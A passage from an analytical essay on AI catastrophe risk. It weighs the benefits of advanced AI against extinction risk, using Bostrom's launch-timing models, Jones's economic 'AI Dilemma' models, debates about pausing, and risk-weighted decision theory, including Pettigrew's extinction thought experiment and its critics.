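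His models also leave out outcomes worse than death. In them, people either die in the launch or live long lives at least as good as the ones they have now. But a technology that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also keep them in servitude for that long, perhaps under a government or company that controlled the AI. If a year of servitude were as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, a one in ten chance of servitude would cancel out the benefit of a one in ten chance of an equally long ordinary life.

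### Consent

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He agrees that a well-aligned superintelligence would probably extend life enormously, but objects that Bostrom counts only existing people and considers mainly how well their lives go rather than what they want. Häggström expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

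Häggström also objects that readers may take away the bold message that the world should hurry, while the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom answer critics by saying that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. He blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis while leaving the impersonal one for later. Bostrom does say plainly that he is leaving out the impersonal view and that his models don't support any particular policy. But the paper ends with a practical slogan, and a hurried policymaker is more likely to remember that than the conditions.

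Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery supports this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. Bostrom could answer that waiting for permission also imposes a risk of death on people who would have chosen to go ahead. But most people would probably see a difference between dying of old age and dying because a company risked their lives.

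Häggström mentions that launching immediately is sometimes best in Bostrom's model even at a 95% risk, but this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk started at 95% and fell by 10% a year, it would be best to wait 15.5 years.

### The calls to slow down

People who want to slow AI development vary in how much attention they give to the deaths a delay would cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone. On that estimate, a long delay makes sense even for someone who cares only about people alive today. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 31 years, although his table prints 14.3, apparently by mistake. Häggström doesn't estimate the deaths from delay, but argues that nobody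 may take the gamble without asking.

Earlier in 2026, Häggström criticised Amodei for arguing for pressing ahead in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ends by saying that there is no time to lose. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although this would make the cures he predicts in that essay come too late for some people. He gave no figure for how much the extra alignment work during a slowdown would reduce the risk, so we cannot weigh that reduction against the deaths from delay.

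If the slowdown delayed the cures by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime. To break even, a two-year pause would have to cut a 20% risk by 0.16 percentage points on the impersonal view and by about 1.2 points on the person-affecting view. A cut from 20% to 15% would easily be enough, since it would raise a typical person's chance of living to see the cures and surviving the launch from 80% to almost 84%. Even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, the chance would rise slightly, to 81%.

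A long ban on AI is harder to justify, because at least 14% of the people now alive would die within 20 years. If the risk from AI were now 10%, a 20-year ban that removed it completely would still lower the chance that someone alive today survives to benefit from AI, though the same ban would raise that chance if the risk were 30%.

Bostrom's paper also lists ways a pause could do harm beyond the deaths. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move the most dangerous work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

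He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work just before deployment, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, much less than the 1.3 years that works out best in his scenario with a 20% risk. A pause that long would require rival companies, and probably the American and Chinese governments, to agree to stop together. He suggests they might do so for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle.

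## How much extra risk abundance is worth

Bostrom measures the benefits of launching advanced AI mostly in years of life, but people also hope that AI will make them rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published 2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives.

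### A year of growth against a year of risk

Suppose people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption per person (the goods and services each person uses) grows at a rate g each year, but there is a yearly chance d that the AI kills everyone. After T years, the chance that people are still alive is e^(−dT), and if they are, each person consumes e^(gT) times as much as before. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive as soon as people choose T, and that consumption then stays at its new level forever.

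To compare the two, he needs a dollar value for a year of life. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, which is $250,000 a year over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Now let g be 10% and d be 1%. Running the AI for one more year makes people 10% richer in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six years of consumption, which amounts to a loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should keep the AI running. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the loss grows. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, people should

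stop when v = g / d

In this example they should stop when v reaches 10. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the answer, because both multiply the gain and the loss equally.

If d is 2%, the loss from the first year is 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, so people should never switch the AI on. The dividing line is a yearly risk of g/6, or about 1.7%. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model, and he says the plausible range for the real risk includes both. Whether people should run the AI at all therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody can currently measure.

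### Diminishing returns to consumption

The level of wealth at which people should stop depends on utility, the economist's measure of how well someone's life goes. Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0 and that of a year of average American life at 6. He values consumption with the kind of curve that Bostrom used for extra years of life. The higher the curvature, the faster extra consumption loses value.

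With a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7. With a curvature of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on, so utility is bounded and can never rise above 7, however rich people become. With a curvature of 3, the limit is 6.5. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

| Curvature | Highest possible utility | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption afterwards |
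|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 40 | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.57 times today's |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.27 times today's |

With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 has an expected value of about 6.7, which is better than a certain 6. With a curvature of 2, the same gamble offers a two-thirds chance of just under 7, for an expected value of about 4.7, which is much worse than a certain 6. In that case, people should stop taking the risk after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and utility is about 6.4. By then they have gained nearly two fifths of all the utility that extra wealth could give them.

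Faster growth widens the contrast. If AI brought 30% growth at the same 1% risk, people with logarithmic utility should run it for 80 years, accept a 55% risk of extinction and become about 26 billion times as rich. With a curvature of 2, they should run it for about five years and accept a 5% risk, hardly more than before. Few people would want the first gamble, which is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at such levels of wealth. Most empirical estimates of the curvature are also above 1.

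Even people with the same utility curve should accept different levels of risk if their incomes differ. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and should want to switch the AI on even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and should refuse even at a 1% yearly risk. Jones bases his main results on American averages, so they probably understate the risk that people in poor countries would accept for growth, if the growth reached them.

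### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024), a post with the same main title as Jones's paper, extends his model by letting consumption grow by 2% a year without AI. If growth with AI is 10%, a year of AI then adds only eight percentage points, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best time to stop comes after 15 years instead of 37, which reduces the total risk from 31% to 14%.

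Houlden also considers pausing for six months before switching the AI on, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth and that safety research during the pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause is worthwhile only when the curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases the delay in getting richer outweighs the extra safety, with losses of around 0.4%. The pause achieves little when curvature is high, because people would run the AI only briefly and face little total risk anyway.

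He then asks how long the best pause would be if the risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had sometimes returned a good answer instead of the best one. The corrected results include worthwhile pauses that his published table had missed, so the original results understate the value of pausing in this model.

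### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk, like the transition risk in earlier sections. People either launch the AI for good or never launch it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, with later years counting for less. The highest acceptable risk is then

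1 − (value of the future without AI / value of the future with AI)

He considers AI that brings 10% growth and AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, which he calls a singularity. For each, he also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
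|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than 10% growth. Utility is 6 now and can't exceed 7, so unlimited wealth can improve a year of life by at most a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, they should accept a risk of up to 14% to reach 7 immediately. But ordinary growth would take them towards 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. With a curvature of 1 or less, utility has no limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

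Longer lives matter far more than wealth because they add years instead of improving the years people already have. With a curvature of 2, each added year is worth between 6 and 7 units of utility, and in the model the hundredth extra year is worth no less than the first. Jones says that deaths prevented are "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI halved the death rate but growth stayed at 2%, the acceptable risk would be about 26%.

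However, part of this effect comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example without discounting, he assumes that the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. The population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare should accept up to a 50% risk. But this assumes there is room for twice as many people. If resources limited the population, longer lives would mean fewer births, and total years lived would stay the same. Longer lives would then justify almost no extra risk on the impersonal view, unless they were better in some other way, though they would still justify a great deal on a person-affecting view.

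The same assumption explains Jones's most surprising result. When he gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. With the greater weight, the value of later years shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% with it, because the lower death rate adds half a percentage point to population growth. The future therefore counts for roughly eleven times as much with AI. If a population of 8 billion grew by that extra half a percentage point a year for 10,000 years, it would reach about 4 × 10³¹, far more than the 10²³ that Bostrom thought the whole Virgo Supercluster could support.

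harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post, lets AI raise the birth rate as well. If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. The author then applies diminishing returns to the number of people. A logarithmic curve brings the acceptable risk down to 36%, and a more steeply flattening one to 8%. In this model, then, the value of having more people can matter more than the value of being richer.

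### How good life already is

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), reaches much more cautious conclusions than Jones does. It assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that people discount the future by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, people would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction for this faster growth. With a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, people would accept only 0.28%, and with a curvature of 2 about 0.001%.

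Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they set the value of life. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive, and treat life at that minimum as no better than death. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, presumably because they entered today's consumption in dollars. On that assumption, people are already so close to the highest possible utility that growth can hardly help them. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Using his figure and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

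So the acceptable risk depends on both the curvature and how good we think life is today compared with the best that wealth could make it. People who think ordinary life is already close to that limit should risk very little for abundance.

### Paying to reduce the risk

We can use these acceptable risks to judge whether to launch AI at all, but not how much safety work is worth when AI is coming anyway. Jones (2025) addresses that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counting only the remaining lives of people alive today. He starts by noting that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of America's output per person.

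How much of that people should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In his main example there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of what can be removed. On these assumptions Americans should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

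Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average the best level of spending was 8.1% of output, and in about two thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It would also be zero in the main example if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so the simulations mainly show that many combinations of plausible guesses justify large budgets. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

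The benefits of AI enter this calculation by raising the value of the lives people would lose. If AI made those lives worth $15 million each, the best level of spending would rise from 15.8% to 20.2%. Adding a modest concern for future generations, equivalent to counting one more population the size of today's, would raise it to 29.5%. But the case for spending doesn't depend on either change. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

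### What abundance adds to the scale

Jones's acceptable risks can be used to calculate how much the upside adds to the value of preventing extinction. With 10% growth and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, so the future with AI is worth 1 / (1 − 0.049), or about 1.05 times the future without it. Each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is therefore worth 5% more than it would be if AI brought no benefits. If people also live twice as long, it is worth about 41% more. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic rubric, these increases add about 0.04 and 0.3 points to the scale of preventing AI catastrophe. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth adds about 0.4 points and infinite consumption adds 2.4.

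For anyone who accepts a bounded utility curve, wealth alone barely changes the scale of AI as a cause. With a curvature of 2, an average American year already has six sevenths of the highest possible utility. If the whole future were like that and only each person's consumption mattered, F, the value of surviving futures, would be about 0.86. With a 0.8 chance of survival, preventing catastrophe would then have 1.5 times the scale of improving surviving futures. MacAskill's much lower estimate of F depends on things the consumption curve leaves out, such as population size and the kinds of experience people have.

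The ceiling might also rise. Houlden mentions Trammell's point that a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine. New inventions may make possible lives that no amount of today's goods could provide. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, infinite consumption would be worth more than twice as much as life today, and people should accept a much higher risk to get it. But a curve estimated from how people spend money now gives no evidence about how far the ceiling could rise.

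Jones's models also leave out lasting bad futures. An AI either kills everyone at once or makes everyone who survives richer. Suppose that launching AI would otherwise bring infinite consumption, but there is a 10% chance that it leads to a permanent dictatorship in which a year of life is worth 1 instead of 7. That is as bad as an 8.6% risk of extinction, which exceeds the 7.1% that people should accept with a curvature of 2. If a year under the dictatorship were worth −7, a 3.6% chance of it would be enough to exceed that limit. A more equal distribution also matters, because the models give everyone the average consumption, while a few owners might take most of the growth.

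These models may also understate the harm of extinction. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a random 10% of the population, a problem also raised with Bostrom's calculation. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity, because someone who dies can leave children behind. They add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble, will probably make the decision for everyone.

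Discounting removes most future people from the calculation. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a curvature of 1.5 and the assumptions above, launching an AI that was certain to kill everyone would be worthwhile if it did so at least 196 years after launch. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future, which is why that percentage matches the immediate risk they would accept. Someone who counts all future people equally should reject that launch. In Jones's model, the risk worth taking for wealth alone, even infinite wealth, falls to zero as the discount rate falls to the point where all years count equally.

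## Risk-averse rules for weighing catastrophe against utopia

In Jones's models, people turn down gambles on great wealth because extra consumption soon stops improving their lives much. They still maximise expected value, and their caution comes entirely from the shape of the utility curve. Some philosophers think that even after a person has settled how good each outcome would be, she may give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. On this view, the upside of AI could count for much less, because a near-best future is one of the less likely outcomes.

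People use "risk aversion" for at least three attitudes, which have different consequences for AI:

- *A curved value function.* Each extra unit of something, such as money, adds less value than the one before.
- *Extra weight on worse outcomes.* Every unit adds the same value, but the person still prefers a safe option to a gamble that is slightly better on average.
- *Wanting to make a difference.* The person dislikes the chance that her own effort will achieve nothing, even if the world is in no more danger.

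### Weighting outcomes by rank

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher called Sheila who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

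The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this choice. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, worth x₁, x₂ and x₃ from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its expected value is

x₁ + (p₂ + p₃) × (x₂ − x₁) + p₃ × (x₃ − x₂)

The person gets at least x₁ whatever happens. She has a chance of p₂ + p₃ of doing better than that, and a chance of p₃ of doing better still. Buchak applies a function r to these chances:

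risk-weighted value = x₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂)

The function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and its shape depends on the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, and Sheila values the risky reserve at only 25 species. In this case, the formula gives the average result of drawing from the gamble twice and keeping the worse draw.

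### Extinction, mediocrity and utopia

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction (worth 0), a 76% chance of a mediocre future (worth 0.05) and a 4% chance of a near-best future (worth 1). S is then 0.8 and F is just under 0.1, almost the same as in the running example. The table shows the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from one future to another.

| From | To | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
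|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Mediocre | 0.0005 | 0.000805 |
| Mediocre | Near-best | 0.0095 | 0.000855 |

Under plain expected value, moving one percentage point of probability from a mediocre to a near-best future is worth 19 times as much as moving one from extinction to a mediocre future. If we instead square the probability of reaching at least a given level of value, the two are worth nearly the same. Reducing extinction risk by one point raises the chance of at least a mediocre future from 80% to 81%, which adds 0.81² − 0.80² = 0.0161 to its weight. Raising the chance of a near-best future from 4% to 5% adds only 0.05² − 0.04² = 0.0009, about an eighteenth as much. This nearly cancels the 19-fold difference in value.

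The comparison is sensitive to how cautious the person is. The next table uses r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution.

| k | Certain number of species worth as much as a 50% chance of 100 | Value of a point from mediocre to near-best, relative to a point from extinction to mediocre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.06 |

Risk aversion also makes scale depend on how much of a problem people solve. Under expected value, turning every mediocre future into a near-best one is worth 72 times as much as removing all risk of extinction, and the ratio is the same if people solve only 1% of each problem. With squaring, the ratio is 34 for solving both problems completely but only 4 for solving 1% of each. Under squaring, raising the chance of a near-best future from 50% to 51% counts for far more than raising it from 4% to 5%, so a cautious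 person should see more value in a large joint effort than in the same work done by a few people alone.

Applying a risk-averse rule to Forethought's scale can count caution twice, because the scale rests on choices between certain futures and gambles, and a cautious person's answers already include her caution. Suppose she valued the mediocre future at 0.05 because she thought it as good as a 5% chance of a near-best one. If her r is p², the mediocre future is worth 0.05², or 0.0025, to her. Moving a point from mediocre to near-best is then worth about 22 times as much as moving a point from extinction to mediocre. The near-equality therefore holds only for someone who judged the mediocre future to be worth 0.05 without thinking about gambles.

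The weighting also weakens Moorhouse and MacAskill's earlier inference that anyone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of a best feasible future must value that utopia at more than 0.1. Squaring the probability lowers this threshold to 0.01, so the preference is compatible with a very low F.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

Now suppose that 4 of the 76 points for the mediocre future belong instead to a terrible one, as bad as a near-best future is good. If humanity survives, the chance of a terrible future is then one in twenty, and F falls to 0.045. People who prevent extinction usually can't choose which future follows, so the last row spreads the point taken from extinction across the surviving futures in proportion to their probabilities.

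| From | To | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Mediocre | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| Mediocre | Near-best | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| Terrible | Mediocre | 0.0105 | 0.0201 |
| Extinction | Usual mix of surviving futures | 0.00045 | −0.0002 |

Preventing extinction is still good under expected value, but slightly harmful with squaring. Each percentage point of extinction risk removed adds a twentieth of a point to the chance of the terrible future, and squaring gives that outcome enough extra weight to outweigh the gains from the other nineteen twentieths. In this example, preventing extinction becomes harmful with squaring once the chance of the terrible future passes about 3%.

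The third row matters more for AI. With squaring, moving a point from terrible to mediocre is worth about 23 times as much as moving one from mediocre to near-best. Both changes raise F, so F still matters when worse outcomes get extra weight. But the extra weight is a reason to work on preventing the worst futures in which humanity survives before trying to achieve the best.

### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

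Pettigrew uses the same theory to reach an alarming conclusion. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column of the table gives each future's weight in the risk-weighted sum for someone whose k is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
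| A long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7 million |

Pettigrew assumes the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the weighting makes the miserable one count almost five times as much.

A donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Under expected value, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best, adding about a billion happy years. For someone whose k is above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is best, doing nothing comes next, and the Happy Future Fund is worst. On Pettigrew's figures,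 the switch happens at a k of about 1.4, which isn't extreme, since someone with a k of 1.5 would choose 36 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100.

The result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but only if the happy future is very unlikely. Suppose the happy future stays 100 times as likely as the miserable one. A donor with a k of 1.5 should then go back to preventing extinction if the happy future has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a donor with a k of 2 should do so if it has more than about a 1 in 100 chance. Many people who work on AI would put the chance of a very good long future higher than that.

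The result also depends on how good the happy future is. Pettigrew allows that art and science might make it better than its pleasures alone suggest, without making the miserable future any worse. At a k of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if they multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5. At 1.6, even a factor of 8 isn't enough.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend funding extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with consequentialism, but says he doesn't know what to conclude himself.

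Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a mediocre or happy one is better than turning it into extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People want children, so voluntary extinction would fail, and violent methods could make a miserable future more likely. A great war might leave survivors in a worse world, and advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

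They also describe a case that casts doubt on the theory itself. Each of two planets will become a utopia (worth 100) or a dystopia (worth −100), and the same thing will happen on both. Utopia has a 70% chance. With r(p) = p², each planet is worth −2, so the inhabitants of the first would rather go extinct. If they do so now, the second planet still faces the gamble, and the risk-weighted value is −2. If they wait before going extinct, there is a 50% chance that they will find a way to prevent civilisation on the second planet too. Waiting could prevent a gamble they think is bad, yet its risk-weighted value is lower, at −15.5. The added possibility that both planets end up empty cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory.

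### Wanting to make a difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that "risk aversion" can mean two different things. In its example, Evie has $1,000 to give away and thinks that preventing extinction does the most good on average. But the chance that her money will save humanity may be one in a trillion trillion, so she gives to a malaria charity instead. Evie is avoiding the risk that *she* achieves nothing. Someone who was cautious about the world as a whole might have more reason to prevent extinction, because extinction is one of the worst things that could happen.

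They show that Evie's kind of caution can lead someone to choose an option that is worse for the world. Suppose a coin toss and her choice together determine how good the world will be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A improves it by 10 either way, while option B improves it by 0 on heads and 21 on tails. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference picks A. But A gives equal chances of a world worth 20 and one worth 10, while B gives equal chances of 21 and 10, so B is better for the world. If she values the difference she makes by its square root, she will prefer A as long as B's improvement on tails is below 40.

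Groups of risk-averse people can do worse still. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm and a risky one that saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. Both donors choose the safe project, so together they save four lives and do the slight harm twice. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Similarly, if AI safety researchers each avoid speculative approaches because they would probably fail, the field may never try the one that would have worked.

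Greaves and colleagues don't say that it is always wrong to want to make a difference. Someone might want to because it would give her life more meaning, but they argue that the desire isn't pure benevolence. Her wish to be sure of achieving something may help her choose a job, but it has no bearing on the scale of AI as a problem.

This attitude is also hard to apply consistently, because almost any ambitious project could backfire. According to the essay *Better difference-making views*, it therefore tends to favour doing nothing. Suppose a project could cause a tornado through some chain of accidents, and doing nothing is equally likely to cause one, but in different circumstances. The project puts the world in no more danger, yet it gives the donor some chance of causing a tornado and an equal chance of preventing one. If she dislikes risk in her own impact, that counts against the project.

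### How risk attitudes reorder causes

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report by Laura Duffy, estimates how much these attitudes matter in practice. It compares charities that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk under several decision rules. Buchak's rule gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, and another rule gives extra weight to the cases in which the donor's own money does nothing or causes harm. Duffy also models ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on very uncertain probabilities.

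The table shows some of Duffy's results. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good for each $1,000, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the donation is worse than not donating. Duffy advises comparing scores only within a column, since the units can change between rules. "Short" effects last 100 to 1,000 years and "long" ones 10,000 to 100,000.

| Project | Expected value | Own difference, moderate caution | Worst outcomes, moderate caution | Worst outcomes plus strong ambiguity aversion |
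|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky work on catastrophes, long effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative work on catastrophes, long effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky work on catastrophes, short effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative work on catastrophes, short effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project has the highest expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. It still ranks first for a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, provided she trusts her probability estimates, but it ranks last for a donor who is cautious about the difference her own money makes. Even slight caution of this second kind is enough to reject all the catastrophe projects that Duffy models. Someone would reject them if she would give up saving 10 lives for certain only for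 at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, whereas an expected-value maximiser would need just over 1%. Conservative work does much better if the donor values lowering the probability of catastrophe in itself, whether or not her money turns out to be what prevented one.

Duffy says many of her inputs are guesses and that she models a single donation, not years of giving. Her longest effects last 100,000 years, far short of the billion years that Forethought considers, and she leaves possible future suffering for later work. She also models only catastrophe prevention, so the table doesn't show how work on F would rank. Since such work often has a small chance of a very large and lasting effect, its rank would probably change from column to column, much as the risky project's does.

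### Being cautious on behalf of others

Anyone who affects the AI transition is taking risks for billions of other people. Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew supports a weaker version with the example of a climber roped to the eight people she is leading. If she falls on the next section, everyone will be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and that people who choose for others should generally give extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are fairly cautious, he suggests that even a donor who likes risk might have to prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

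He doesn't think the most cautious person should always decide, since it is permissible for governments to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think them too dangerous. He also limits the rule to choices that might do harm. If a trip to Budapest would be very good and one to Bucharest either good or wonderful, it isn't wrong to choose Bucharest for a cautious friend. His rule therefore gives no special reason for caution about work that might turn a mediocre future into a near-best one, as long as failure would leave people no worse off.

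Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent explains the climbing case better. The leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm they haven't agreed to. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who agrees to it, even if she knows nothing about his general attitude to risk. Applied to AI, this supports Häggström's demand that the public agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but it doesn't imply that we should give extra weight to bad outcomes when measuring how much is at stake.

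They also argue that a person's attitude to risk probably isn't part of what is good for her. Buchak's theory allows Ann and Bob both to prefer a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. It also allows both to prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. Suppose one policy gives Ann the certain small benefit and Bob the 1% chance of the large one, while another gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2% chance. Both prefer the first policy. But officials can arrange the second policy so that it always gives the same benefits to the same number of people as the first, and differs only in who gets them. An impartial official would then think the policies equally good. If people's attitudes to risk were part of their interests, she would have to judge the first policy better, because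 both people prefer it.

Deferring to future people's attitudes to risk raises another difficulty, because what we do now affects who will exist and what they will be like. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose life will be either very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parents have, deferring to that child's attitude to risk would imply that they should have had the other. The AI transition will shape the outlook of everyone born after it, so there may be no fixed answer to what risks future people would want us to take.

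### Do gambles average out?

Defenders of expected value often reply that a cautious person who faces many gambles should be almost risk-neutral about each, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. This holds when the gambles are independent and their payoffs add together. With r(p) = p², a single 50% chance of 100 is worth 25. A hundred such gambles, judged together, average 5,000 in total and almost always yield between 4,000 and 6,000. Their risk-weighted value is about 4,700, or 47 each, close to the expected 50.

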